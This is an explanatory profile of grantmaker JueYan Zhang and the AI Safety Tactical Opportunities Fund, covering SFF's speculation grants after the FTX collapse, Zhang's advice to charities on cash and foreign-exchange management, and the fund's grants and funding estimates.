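# JueYan Zhang and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

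## Zhang's path into grantmaking and the funding shortage of 2022 and 2023

JueYan Zhang is a grantmaker and former hedge fund manager in San Francisco who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). The fund pools money from several donors, and Zhang chooses the grants. It aims to make catastrophes from advanced AI less likely and less severe, mainly through fast grants. It opened in September 2023 and has since raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, its page on Manifund, a public platform for listing and paying grants.

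Zhang has written little in public. In December 2025, one post and six comments appeared on Zhang's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In the post, Zhang advises charities on holding cash. Three of the comments are about banking and investment, and the other three are about a different funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). None mentions AISTOF. The rest of the public record is mostly short biographies on other organisations' websites, the fund's descriptions of itself and Zhang's notes on individual grants.

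### From a hedge fund to grantmaking

Zhang holds bachelor's degrees in business administration and statistics from the University of California, Berkeley, and spent ten years "earning to give" (taking well-paid work in order to donate much of the income) by managing a hedge fund. The fullest biography, *JueYan Zhang* from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds research, does not name the employer. Only The Org's *Jueyan Zhang*, an entry in a business directory, states that Zhang worked at the asset manager BlackRock, running a systematic fixed-income portfolio (bonds traded by rule). The same entry also places Zhang's grantmaking at BlackRock, which looks like a garbled reading of an older biography, so I would not rely on the entry.

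This grantmaking was probably the "20-evaluator grants process" that Zhang claims in the Forum profile to have built and led. Zhang does not name its donors or give its dates or the sums involved. The process probably came before AISTOF, in which case Zhang had organised a large panel of evaluators before taking on a fund with a single manager.

The other roles listed vary between biographies. A third biography, *JueYan Zhang*, comes from Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies.

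| Role | Founders Pledge (probably before September 2023) | Forum profile (as of December 2025) | Schmidt Sciences (as of September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager of AISTOF | no | yes | yes |
| SFF speculation grantor | yes | yes | yes |
| Boards of Suvita and Family Empowerment Media | yes | yes | yes |
| Adviser to a charity incubator | yes, as Charity Entrepreneurship | yes, as Charity Entrepreneurship | yes, as Ambitious Impact |
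| Board of Rethink Priorities, a think tank | yes | yes | no |
| Chair of the Founders Pledge investment committee | yes | yes | no |

The date of the Founders Pledge text is inferred from the fact that it does not mention AISTOF. The incubator's name is another clue, since Charity Entrepreneurship became Ambitious Impact in 2024. Zhang's Forum profile mentions AISTOF but uses the incubator's old name, so Zhang probably wrote it in the fund's first year and did not update it. If so, the Schmidt Sciences text is the most recent of the three, and Zhang may have left the Rethink Priorities and Founders Pledge positions by the time it appeared. The text may also list only some of Zhang's positions.

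Zhang helped to provide seed funding for the global health charities Suvita, which sends vaccination reminders to parents in India, and Family Empowerment Media, which broadcasts radio programmes on family planning in Nigeria. So Zhang's experience as a donor extended beyond AI and included backing charities before they had much of a record.

### The hole that FTX left

Very few people supplied most of the money for AI safety in 2022. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Around 2020 it expected to have about $14 billion for all its causes. There were also a few much smaller funds, including SFF, which runs grant evaluations for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

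Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX made its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a fortune estimated at $24 billion in the first half of 2022, and he said he would give away essentially all of it. His foundation's Future Fund began making grants that year, partly through outsiders, to find ideas that its own staff would probably miss. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes giving individuals budgets that expired after six months. They found their own grant ideas and dealt with the applicants themselves, and the fund paid them according to the quality and volume of their grants.

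Hours before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer support them. The fund had committed about $160 million in grants by then, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement. Some grantees would not receive the money they had been promised. Others had already been paid and feared a clawback, in which a court recovers past payments to repay a bankrupt company's creditors.

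People on the EA Forum reacted quickly. On 12 November 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky urged recipients not to harm themselves by returning money for services they had already provided. The next day Kat Woods announced emergency funding from Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, for grantees who would be substantially helped by less than $10,000. On 16 November Bastian Stern posted *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. The call also covered people who had received FTX money and wanted to set it aside for creditors or depositors. Another group offered microgrants of up to $2,000 from a pot of $6,000. Most of these offers were tiny compared with the commitments of $160 million, and only Open Philanthropy was big enough to fill much of the gap.

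Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would have to raise its bar for "longtermist" grants, which fund work meant to protect the long-run future, including AI safety, but that it did not yet know by how much. Its reasons included the loss of FTX and growth in both the number of people seeking such grants and its own spending. Rethink Priorities wrote that it needed new donors after the end of the Future Fund, and the Centre for Effective Altruism warned of likely cuts to its conferences.

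### How a speculation grant works

SFF handled urgent requests through a programme it had started earlier in 2022, before the crash. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* described a group of about 20 volunteers with a combined budget of about $4 million. One was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charitable organisations as he saw fit.

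Zhang became one of these grantors, whom SFF now calls speculators, but it is not clear when, or which grants Zhang made. In February 2025, SFF's public list named 18 of about 40 speculators, and Zhang was not among those named.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes this unusual mechanism. An organisation fills in SFF's full application, which also enters it for the next regular round. Any speculator who likes the proposal can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week, though SFF promises no deadline. The speculator is expected to notify the others but does not need their consent. SFF pays the grant, subtracts it from that speculator's budget and later uses the regular round to judge whether the grant was a good idea.

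That judgement comes from the S-process, SFF's method for combining the opinions of several evaluators. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, given how much the applicant has already received. Software combines these estimates into recommended grants. For speculation grants, SFF runs the software again in a special mode, leaving out the views of the speculator under review if they are also an evaluator. The most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar as $1 or less. A $100,000 grant can therefore score at most $100,000.

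Tallinn then decides how much money to put back into the speculators' budgets in total, and SFF divides it in proportion to the scores:

*amount returned to a speculator for a grant = grant's score × (total to be returned ÷ sum of all scores)*

SFF calls the claim to this later payment an "impact future", by analogy with a financial contract that settles at a price nobody yet knows. The speculator never receives money personally. The budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how far SFF intends to follow the speculator's advice.

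In a hypothetical example, Ada and Ben each have a budget of $200,000. Ada gives $100,000 to a research group, and Ben gives $100,000 to a training course. In the next round, the evaluators score Ada's grant at $80,000 and Ben's at $20,000. Tallinn decides to return a total of $240,000, which is 2.4 times the sum of the scores. Ada gets back $192,000 and now has $292,000 to give. Ben gets back $48,000 and has $148,000. Their combined budget has grown from $400,000 to $440,000 because Tallinn returned more than the speculators had spent.

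Meanwhile, the evaluators in the same round decide how much each organisation should receive in total. Suppose they recommend $250,000 for the research group and $60,000 for the training course. The group has already received $100,000, so it gets another $150,000. The course has also received $100,000, so it gets nothing more, but it keeps the extra $40,000.

A speculator who wants a larger budget should thus fund whatever the next panel will admire. Andrew Critch, who designed the programme with Oliver Habryka, introduced it to the Forum in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* (Critch, 2022), and a commenter there warned that this incentive could reward harmful grants. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of looking better than all the other speculation grants combined, but does more harm than good on average. If a score cannot fall below zero, a speculator who cares only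 about the budget gains from the good outcome and loses no more from a disaster than from an ordinary failure. The gain is larger still if every other speculator refuses, since one person then collects most of the returned money. The commenter linked this to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the most optimistic member of a group to act when anyone in it can act alone.

I think the objection is right about the formula, since SFF's published rules cap a score from above and mention no negative scores. But speculators stand to gain influence over future grants, not income, and SFF warns that a badly judged grant can damage the reputations of both the speculator and the recipient. SFF also tells speculators that they may spend on things the panel is unlikely to value. The early grants suggest that several speculators were not seeking prestige in AI safety at all. The 24 grants on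 SFF's first list total about $1.7 million and include $190,000 for the Language Model Safety Fund, but also $30,000 for a mathematics circle in Eugene, Oregon, and $20,000 for a cave exploration society.

The programme grew quickly after FTX failed. By 3 December 2022, when Critch posted on the EA Forum, about 20 grantors had roughly $10 million between them. In February 2025 there were about 40, with $20 million. By then, applicants also needed one of the programme's grants to be guaranteed consideration in the regular rounds, which provide SFF's main funding.

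### Zhang's comments on SFF

Zhang's three remarks about SFF, collected in *All of JueYan's Comments + Replies*, come from a Forum discussion about Tallinn's decision to double the speculation budgets "in response to the recent extraordinary need", not from the one under Critch's post. Other participants were debating the failure of FTX, so the exchange dates from the last weeks of 2022 or very soon after.

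One participant had welcomed the larger budgets. Zhang replied that, as far as Zhang knew, the main grant cycle's budget was not increasing. The doubling would bring forward a larger share of the next round's money, which could "smooth out consumption" (an economics term for drawing on future income to avoid a sudden drop in spending) and help with acute needs. An organisation that mistook this for new money would plan badly, because a large speculation grant in December could mean a small grant, or none, from the following round.

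SFF's rules support Zhang's account, with one exception. SFF subtracts whatever an organisation receives early from its later recommendation, as it did for the research group in the example. An organisation receives extra money only when a speculator gives more than the panel would have given, as Ben did. The amounts were large for a fund of this size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) estimated that the whole regular round for the second half of the year would distribute about $8 million, less than the $10 million that speculators could commit by December.

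In the same reply, Zhang agreed that funding was "shrinking quite a lot", especially for longtermist organisations and "meta" ones (those that support the effective altruism movement itself), and that "folks should plan accordingly". This was sensible advice for 2023, but it did not hold indefinitely. By September 2026, Stan (2026) was reporting in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* on a possible $40 billion a year in funding that depended on two stock market listings.

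In the other two comments, Zhang answered practical questions. Zhang said that SFF routinely funded both specific projects and organisations' general costs, and that it interpreted "specific project" broadly. When asked whether individuals could apply, Zhang said that recipients had to be charities or projects hosted by a charity. The usual arrangement is fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives money and passes it on to a person or project that isn't a registered charity. On SFF's early list, for example, the Players Philanthropy Fund received the grants for the Language Model Safety Fund.

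Zhang thought SFF was unlikely to be a good fit for most individuals. Zhang believed that Nonlinear could arrange grants to US citizens and that Open Philanthropy should be able to fund individuals generally, but that its staff were "quite bandwidth-constrained at the moment". An individual researcher who needed money quickly therefore faced a shortage of grantmakers' time as well as of money. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants, a spin-off of SFF with Tallinn as its main funder, tried to shorten the wait by aiming for decisions within 60 days. AISTOF opened that September, ten months after FTX failed. The timing suggests the fund may have been Zhang's response to the shortage, but Zhang's Forum comments do not make that connection.

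## Zhang's 2023 advice to charities on holding cash and foreign currency

About a year after the exchange over SFF's budgets, Zhang published *Cash and FX management for EA organizations* (2023), which gives charities practical advice on managing cash and foreign exchange ("FX"). Zhang had recently helped some grantees of Open Philanthropy, SFF and the charity evaluator GiveWell to manage their cash, and thought that effective altruist organisations were "collectively quite bad at this". The post is Zhang's only one on the Forum, and it does not discuss AISTOF or risks from AI.

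The post dates from the last three months of 2023. Zhang includes Metro Bank, a British lender rescued that October, among the banks that had failed or nearly failed "this year". AISTOF was then at most a few months old.

Zhang made four recommendations. He estimated that following them would take the median organisation 15 to 30 hours of staff time and benefit it about as much as raising 5% more money.

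### Two banks and a daily sweep

Zhang first advised charities to have accounts at two or more banks, linked so that money can move quickly between them. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per bank in the US and £85,000 in the UK. A charity with $1 million at a single American bank therefore had $750,000 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) did not insure. Depositors lost nothing in the 2023 bank rescues, but Zhang warned that they might lose money in future ones.

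A charity has to open the second account before trouble starts, because banks often collapse over a weekend, while opening an account usually takes weeks and can take about ten hours of staff time. Zhang suggested that one of the banks should be so large that a government would probably protect it, such as JP Morgan Chase or HSBC. A commenter added that a second account also helps when an administrative mistake locks a charity out of the first, since losing access to most of its cash is much less serious than losing access to all of it.

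The second recommendation was to earn interest through a "sweep". Each day the bank takes spare cash out of the charity's checking account and invests it overnight in a money market fund, which holds very short-term, low-risk debt and aims to keep its share price at exactly $1. The money is available again the next morning. Zhang compared three average US interest rates:

| Where the cash sits | Rate in Zhang's post | Interest on $1 million in a year |
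|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.07% | $700 |
| Savings account | 0.45% | $4,500 |
| Money market | 5.33% | $53,300 |

Moving $1 million from savings to a sweep would earn another $48,800 a year. Zhang called this a free lunch, with the bank earning roughly that much less. Zhang's figure for the sweep's yield was a little high for a typical fund. Crane Data's *Crane 100 MF Index Dips to 3.77%* (2025) gives an average yield of 5.20% at the end of 2023, but the difference is only $1,300 a year on $1 million.

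Zhang recommended funds that hold government debt, have at least $10 billion under management and offer the highest yield after fees. "Prime" funds can also lend to banks, which brings back the risk the charity was trying to avoid. Zhang did not think changing banks for another 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points was usually worth it. Earning interest on restricted grants could be complicated, because a donor who limits how a charity may use a grant sometimes limits the use of the interest too.

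One of Open Philanthropy's grantees had spent five hours opening a Chase account with a sweep and was earning about $40,000 more a month. At the rates Zhang quoted, that implies a balance of more than $9 million, which means few small charities could expect a similar gain.

Zhang's terms could mislead a reader who asked a bank for a "government-guaranteed money market account". At an American bank, a money market account is usually an insured deposit that pays little. Money Tracker Daily's *Daily Money Brief, Nov 17, 2026* (2026) quotes an average rate of 0.64% from the FDIC for November 2026. The higher rate comes from a money market *fund*, and the government guarantees the bonds in the fund, not the fund's shares.

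One commenter asked Chase about the sweep and was told that it was an investment, that the FDIC did not insure it and that it could lose value. The commenter then asked whether there was an insured version. Another commenter replied that the fund Zhang had linked to held US Treasury debt, so the risk was "presumably negligible". The second commenter also mentioned Insured Cash Sweep accounts, which spread a deposit across many banks so that more of it falls under the insurance limit, though generally at a lower interest rate.

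The reply seems right for large balances. Money market funds have occasionally lost money, and a few fell below $1 a share in the 2008 financial crisis. But regulators then tightened the rules, and government funds must now keep at least 99.5% of their assets in cash, government securities and loans secured on them, according to Kiplinger's *The Best Money Market Funds to Buy*. In a rough comparison on the Forum in 2019, Antigravity Investments, a firm that advised charities on their cash, put the yearly chance of losing uninsured money at a randomly chosen bank at about 1 in 3,500, and the chance of a randomly chosen money market fund falling in value at about 1 in 6,400. These estimates rest on very few losses, but they give a charity with $1 million no reason to prefer a bank deposit. A charity with less than $250,000 is fully insured at an ordinary bank, so the sweep would only help it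 earn more interest.

### Holding and converting foreign currency

Zhang's third recommendation was to hold currencies in the same proportions as the charity spends them. In Zhang's example, an organisation spends 60% of its money in dollars, 20% in euros and 20% in pounds. Suppose it keeps all its reserves, worth $1 million, in pounds because they pay the most interest, and the pound then falls by 7% against both other currencies. The $200,000 meant for British costs still covers them, but the $800,000 meant for dollar and euro costs is now worth $744,000, leaving the charity $56,000 short. If it had held the three currencies in proportion, it could still have paid for everything.

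Zhang described a 7% move as about one standard deviation. If exchange rates followed a normal distribution, the pound would fall by at least that much about one time in six.

Zhang says the higher interest does not make up for this risk because of "covered-interest rate parity". If pounds pay 5% a year and dollars 4%, a contract to exchange pounds for dollars in a year will price the pound about 1% below today's rate, which cancels the extra interest. Strictly, this applies only to a charity that signs such a contract. One that holds pounds without a contract may come out ahead or behind, and its expected gain need not be exactly zero. Still, a charity that must pay salaries in dollars has little reason to take that risk.

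A British charity with costs in pounds should therefore convert a dollar grant to pounds immediately. Zhang made exceptions for currencies that account for less than 10% of spending, where another bank account would be more trouble than it was worth, and for many emerging-market currencies. Some of these steadily lose value under capital controls (legal limits on moving money across borders), and accounts that pay interest in them can be hard to find. Charities with costs in these currencies may do better to hold dollars, euros or pounds until they need to pay.

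The last recommendation was to measure the total cost of each currency exchange. Many providers advertise "no fees" but make money by offering a poor exchange rate. Zhang had seen total costs for major currencies range from 0.01% to 12%.

The payment service Wise quoted £813.59 for $1,000 and $986.22 for £813.59. Exchanging the money both ways would therefore lose about $14, or 1.4%, so each exchange cost about 0.7%. Zhang found that the same one-way exchange cost 0.2% through a brokerage account, 3.5% at Chase and 4.6% at PayPal. For $1 million, Wise charged 0.4%. Zhang recommended Wise or the British bank Monzo for most charities' currency exchanges, but warned against keeping most of their cash at Wise, which is not a bank.

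### Is the advice worth 5% more money?

Zhang did not show how the 5% estimate was calculated. It can be tested on a hypothetical American charity that spends $2 million a year, 5% of which is $100,000. The charity keeps six months of reserves, or $1 million, in a savings account. It receives all its donations in dollars but has 30% of its costs in pounds, so it converts $600,000 a year at Chase's rate.

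The charity now follows Zhang's advice. A sweep earns it another 4.88% on its reserves, assuming that funds in pounds pay as much as funds in dollars. Wise saves it 2.8% of every dollar it converts. As a share of its annual spending, it gains:

*4.88% × (months of reserves ÷ 12) + 2.8% × share of costs in the second currency*

This comes to 2.44% + 0.84%, or about 3.3%. That is a lot of money for 30 hours' work, but only two-thirds of the 5% Zhang estimated. To reach 5%, the charity would need about ten months of reserves or would have to spend more than 90% of its budget in the second currency. Zhang's estimate therefore fits a charity that raises money in one country and spends nearly all of it in another, or one with unusually large reserves.

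The second bank and the matched currencies add little to this average because their main purpose is to prevent rare disasters. By Antigravity's figures, the risk of losing the $750,000 above the insurance limit would cost the charity an average of about $200 a year. A missed payroll could do far more damage, so the second account may still be worth having.

Interest rates have fallen since Zhang wrote. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reported that the US Federal Reserve kept its main rate at 3.75% to 4% on 28 October 2026, after raising it in September. Most money market funds yielded 3.75% to 4% that month, according to Kiplinger. The average savings account paid 0.39% in November. The table uses a yield of 3.75% for 2026 and the exchange fees Zhang found.

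| The invented charity's yearly gain | Late 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra interest on $1 million | $48,800 | $33,600 |
| Saving on $600,000 of currency exchange | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Total | $65,600 | $50,400 |
| Share of annual spending | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The gain is now about half of Zhang's 5%, and the charity would need about 15 months of reserves to reach the full amount. The charity still earns $1,680 in the first year for each of the 30 hours, and it keeps earning in later years with little more work. The case is weaker for small organisations because the paperwork takes about as long for a small balance as for a large one. A charity with $50,000 in savings and no foreign costs would gain $1,680 a year in total, which might not cover the cost of staff time in the first year.

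Antigravity's figures for a real organisation support the same conclusion. In a second Forum post, from about the end of 2020, Antigravity Investments estimated that GiveWell had missed about $622,000 of interest in 2019, when the Fed's rate averaged 2.16%. That was 1.5% of GiveWell's spending, on reserves that would cover about nine months of spending. At Zhang's rate of 5.33%, the missed interest would have been just under 4% of spending. GiveWell had told Antigravity that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage its cash more actively.

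A commenter on that second post thought this was a reasonable choice, because the Fed's rate had been close to zero since April 2020 and every additional account brought audits, security checks and changes of signatory. The commenter called better cash management "far from a no-brainer" when staff had other useful work to do. Zhang's post partly answers this objection, because a sweep runs from the charity's existing checking account. But if rates returned to zero, the hypothetical charity would gain almost nothing except the $16,800 on currency exchange.

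### Trouble with opening the accounts

Several readers of Zhang's post had difficulty with the providers it named. One, the founder of a new nonprofit, tried to open the same type of Chase account that Open Philanthropy's grantee had. The online form offered only two kinds of company, neither of which seemed to fit, and the founder concluded that nonprofits could not have the account. Since the grantee had opened one, the obstacle may have been the form rather than the bank's policy. The founder had also found that Monzo accepted only businesses based in the UK and that Wise did not pay interest to customers outside the US. The founder asked for other suggestions, but nobody had offered any by August 2026.

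Another commenter, who worked with Manifund, recommended the financial technology company Mercury but said that its money market sweep was not open to nonprofits. Wise had removed the commenter's organisation from its platform. Zhang agreed that Mercury was pleasant to use but said that panic could spread quickly among its customers, because many were start-ups with balances above the insurance limit and their founders knew one another. Zhang thought Mercury might have collapsed along with Silicon Valley Bank if it had not offered customers a Treasury fund and a way to divide deposits among about 20 banks.

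A third commenter warned that American staff with access to a Wise account might have to report it to the US government as a foreign account. Zhang replied that the requirement probably applied only to staff with authority over the account, and that the form was not onerous.

These problems make 15 to 30 hours look optimistic for a new or unusual organisation. But at least one reader succeeded and said the sweep had "definitely been worth it so far".

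### Zhang's warning about financial advice on the Forum

Zhang ended the post by warning of "serious adverse selection" in the Forum's financial advice, meaning the people best qualified to give it were the least likely to do so. Laws and employers' rules usually prevent investment professionals from commenting, so most of the advice comes from amateurs. Zhang could write the post only because Zhang no longer invested professionally.

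A commenter asked whether Zhang had seen bad advice do well on the Forum or was inferring it from the legal obstacles, and invited Zhang to give examples. Zhang replied that it was "an observation, not an inference". Zhang had made an "admittedly imperfect" list of the ten senior investors best qualified to advise people in effective altruism. At most one of the Forum's top ten investing posts was by someone on the list, and in a quick look through the top comments Zhang found at most two by people on it. Zhang had also invited eight of the ten to discuss investment strategy. Six could meet, and they decided that someone should write a Forum post on why not to take financial advice from the Forum, along with a short guide to the basics. Zhang intended the cash post to serve as the first of these and perhaps, together with a book chapter on charity finance, as the guide.

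This evidence is about who writes the advice, not whether it is wrong. Ten busy people would probably write few of the top posts on any subject, even with no legal obstacles. Zhang described a typical mistake, building elaborate theories without talking to any investors, but did not cite a post as an example. Another commenter then asked for examples of wrong advice, but no answer had appeared by August 2026.

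Antigravity's posts are a partial counterexample, because the firm charged for managing investments and had published detailed advice on the Forum four years before Zhang. Like Zhang, it told charities to move idle cash out of low-interest accounts, and it regarded government money market funds as equivalent to cash. But it also suggested prime funds and very short-term bonds to organisations that wanted a higher yield, while Zhang advised charities to stay with government debt.

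## How the fund has worked since September 2023

Zhang seems to find and check AISTOF's projects largely alone. The fund has about one full-time staff member, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Zhang does not appear to have published a memo, talk or interview explaining the fund. The closest thing to a statement of purpose is the short description on Manifund, which says AISTOF is "structured to be fast and capture emerging opportunities" in a quickly changing field. It gives three example areas: governance (the laws and institutions that control AI), technical alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and evaluations and audits (testing what AI systems can do and checking on their developers).

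AISTOF has no application form. Zhang keeps up with funding opportunities and contacts people who might need money, and sometimes they contact Zhang, according to an unfinished March 2025 draft by Manifold Markets (2025), the prediction-market company where Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, used to work. The draft now carries a warning that it is very out of date, but this description still seemed accurate on 1 November 2026, when Manifund was advising people who wanted AISTOF's money to post a proposal on its public platform and aistof.org showed only the words "Coming Soon". Manifund's *Find funding fast* recommends AISTOF for its speed, though a reader who does not know Zhang has no obvious way to ask for funding.

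Zhang can fund a project without a panel's consent, as SFF's speculators can, but AISTOF has not announced any equivalent of SFF's later review of each grant. Presumably AISTOF's donors judge its grants instead, by deciding whether to give again.

### The donors and the legal form

According to Manifold Markets, the donors who work with AISTOF have medium to high net worth and give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. It is not clear whether they give all of that to AISTOF or divide it among several causes. Even if AISTOF gets all of it, the range is too wide to show how far the fund depends on any one person, since $10 million a year could come from one donor at the top of the range or a hundred at the bottom. AISTOF's description does not name the donors, and there is no formal way for a new one to join. Manifund suggests writing to Zhang on LinkedIn.

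AISTOF is not a donor-advised fund, which in the US is an account at a charity. The donor gives the money away for good, can claim the tax deduction immediately and later recommends grants, which the charity must approve. Some of the language around AISTOF sounds similar. Zhang's Manifund profile uses the title "philanthropic advisor", and Manifund's grant pages describe Zhang as the person who "recommended this grant". This wording doesn't show that AISTOF is a donor-advised fund, because Manifund is the charity that makes those payments and has to approve them whatever kind of fund the money comes from.

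"Pooled fund" is the safer term, because AISTOF uses it and it fits what Zhang does. In a pooled fund, one manager chooses the grants for all donors, whereas each holder of a donor-advised fund recommends grants from their own account. A charity that offers donor-advised funds could still hold AISTOF's pool, and some donors may contribute from their own donor-advised accounts. Neither AISTOF's description nor Manifund's bulletin identifies the charity that holds the money, so the fund's exact legal form is unknown.

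### Two researchers on their way to London

Around the start of 2024, Zhang made two small grants in response to referrals. Each helped a researcher at an American university take a temporary government job in Britain. Manifund's *JueYan*, an old version of Zhang's profile on the platform, lists the grants as $3,000 and $13,000.

The $3,000 went to a researcher whom Zhang calls S. The UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government had set up in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems, had offered S a short contract on a team that evaluates dangerous capabilities. The contract was too short for the institute to sponsor the visa S needed. Zhang got the referral from someone affiliated with the institute who had already given strong suggestions for governance grants. Zhang checked two references, talked to S and agreed to help with the visa fees.

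Zhang reasoned that the grant would improve the government's ability to evaluate AI, inform "thoughtful and effective regulation", and help S prepare for later work in AI auditing. Zhang also considered it "high leverage" because the institute was paying S's salary.

Zhang still needed a charity to pass the money on. Chen called the process "a bit unusual" because recipients normally start a grant on Manifund themselves, whereas Zhang asked Manifund to act as fiscal sponsor. Manifund looked into S's background and work, decided that the grant fitted its charitable purpose and approved it with a 5% fee ($150 on a $3,000 grant). Zhang wanted the money to go out as soon as possible, so the page had only a one-sentence description when Chen approved it, and Zhang offered to write more later. Zhang therefore probably wrote the reasons above after the decision, but may well have had them in mind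 at the time.

Zhang describes J's similar case in *Stipend to enable a US PhD student to move to the UK*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the AI Safety Institute, had cited J's work in discussion papers for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. It then offered J a temporary role to provide technical expertise and find out whether policy work was a good fit.

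The obstacle was the cost of moving. Pre-employment checks meant J would spend at least six weeks in London without pay. DSIT did not cover the flight, and subletting J's home in the US would not quite cover the rent. Zhang judged these problems to be "credible blockers (or extreme anxiety increasers)". A DSIT contact who had worked with Zhang on earlier secondments (temporary posts in another organisation) referred J, and J had written papers with several people Zhang trusted.

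It matters a good deal which of these they were. If J would have stayed in the US without the money, the grant bought a whole placement. If J would have gone anyway, it bought a less stressful move. A rough formula captures the difference:

*cost of one extra placement = size of the grant ÷ chance that the person would not have gone without it*

If there was a 50% chance that J would have turned the job down without the grant, one extra placement cost $26,000. At 10%, it cost $130,000. For S, the same chances put the cost at $6,000 and $30,000. Zhang did not estimate the chance in either case, but S's grant looks cheap even at 10%.

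The leverage argument is weaker than it sounds. A government salary adds to the value of the grant only if the department would otherwise have spent the money on something less useful. If DSIT would otherwise have hired its next-best candidate, Zhang's $13,000 paid for the difference between that candidate and J. Zhang does not discuss this possibility in the notes. But both employers had already made their offers before Zhang agreed to pay, so Zhang was relying on their judgement as well as the referrals. Two reference checks and a conversation therefore seem reasonable for a $3,000 grant.

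Relying on contacts saves time, because Zhang can trust someone whose earlier suggestions turned out well. It also means that a researcher with an equally good offer who knew no one in Zhang's circle might never have heard of the money.

Zhang doesn't mention AISTOF in either note, and describes the grants as part of "my support for secondments and related programs", which could include money from elsewhere. AISTOF is the most likely source, since it had opened a few months earlier and both grants fall within its remit. Neither grant's page covers how the placement went.

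### How much the fund has raised and given

According to a biography that Schmidt Sciences had online in September 2025, and that may be older, AISTOF had raised more than $10 million since it opened and disbursed more than $7 million. The amount raised has since tripled, going by the fund's current description on Manifund. The 150 grants committed average about four a month from September 2023 to November 2026, which is a lot for one person to find and check.

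Disbursed money has left the fund, while committed money is money that AISTOF has promised and may pay in instalments. AISTOF has not published a newer total of its disbursements.

The best record of individual payments is the fund's Manifund account, which shows $4,602,568 given to 46 projects since 2024, an average of about $100,000. AISTOF has raised at least $30 million, so this is at most about 15% of the total. The average grant on Manifund hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so the fund's giving there grew because Zhang made more grants.

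AISTOF's grants outside Manifund are probably bigger. If the fund had committed exactly $30 million to exactly 150 grants, the 104 outside Manifund would average about $244,000. If it had committed only 70% of the $30 million, the share it had disbursed according to the older biography, they would average about $158,000. Both figures are rough, but both are well above the Manifund average.

Manifund has also published estimates of AISTOF's total giving, in the bulletin and in Trace, its database of AI safety grants.

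| Figures as of 1 November 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | Since the fund opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants on AISTOF's Manifund account | $1.75 million (17 grants) | $2.77 million (28 grants) | $4.6 million (46 projects) |
| Trace's estimate of all giving | $15 million | $25 million | $47 million |
| The bulletin's estimate of all giving | about $15 million | $40 million expected | not given |
| AISTOF's own description | not given | not given | more than $30 million raised |

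Trace's $47 million total is mostly guesswork. *Announcing Trace* explains that the site uses rough estimates where a funder has not reported its figures, on the view that guesses are more useful than blanks. Individual grants account for only 9% of the total, or about $4.2 million, which is close to what the Manifund account shows. Subtracting the estimates for 2025 and 2026 leaves $7 million for the earlier period, which matches the amount disbursed according to the Schmidt Sciences biography. Trace therefore probably adds two yearly estimates to that old figure, and it offers little independent evidence.

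The bulletin cites "private communications" as the source for its full-year 2026 forecast of $40 million. Manifund handles some of AISTOF's payments, so it is well placed to hear about the fund's plans, but the forecast cannot be confirmed from the public record. A lower figure of $10 million for 2025 also circulated earlier in 2026. It was calculated by dividing the $30 million raised by three years, not by counting grants.

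The estimates are also hard to reconcile with AISTOF's own description, because a fund that has raised only a little over $30 million cannot give away $47 million. Either the description is out of date and AISTOF has raised much more, or Manifund's estimates are too high. The first seems more likely, since some of Zhang's biographies have also gone a long time without an update. Until AISTOF publishes accounts, the most reliable figures are the $4.6 million in recorded grants and the more than $30 million that the fund says it has raised in donations.

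### Interpretability tools and the Alignment Project

The two researchers' posts came under governance and evaluations. AISTOF has also supported technical alignment, in at least two ways.

One recipient is Neuronpedia, which makes free, open-source tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia received its first $2,500 in July 2023 from Chen and the grantmaker Marcus Abramovitch, when it was still planning to make a game. It later switched to building research tools, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use, and received money from AISTOF, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and Superalignment Fast Grants, an OpenAI programme. Manifund does not give the size or date of AISTOF's grant. Because AISTOF was one of several funders and not the first, it is hard to tell how much difference its money made.

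AISTOF's other known contribution to alignment research is to a much larger pool, the Alignment Project. The British institute that S joined, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs this international programme of research grants. It began on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* records that AISTOF joined the original backers later, together with OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The total then rose by £12 million to £27 million.

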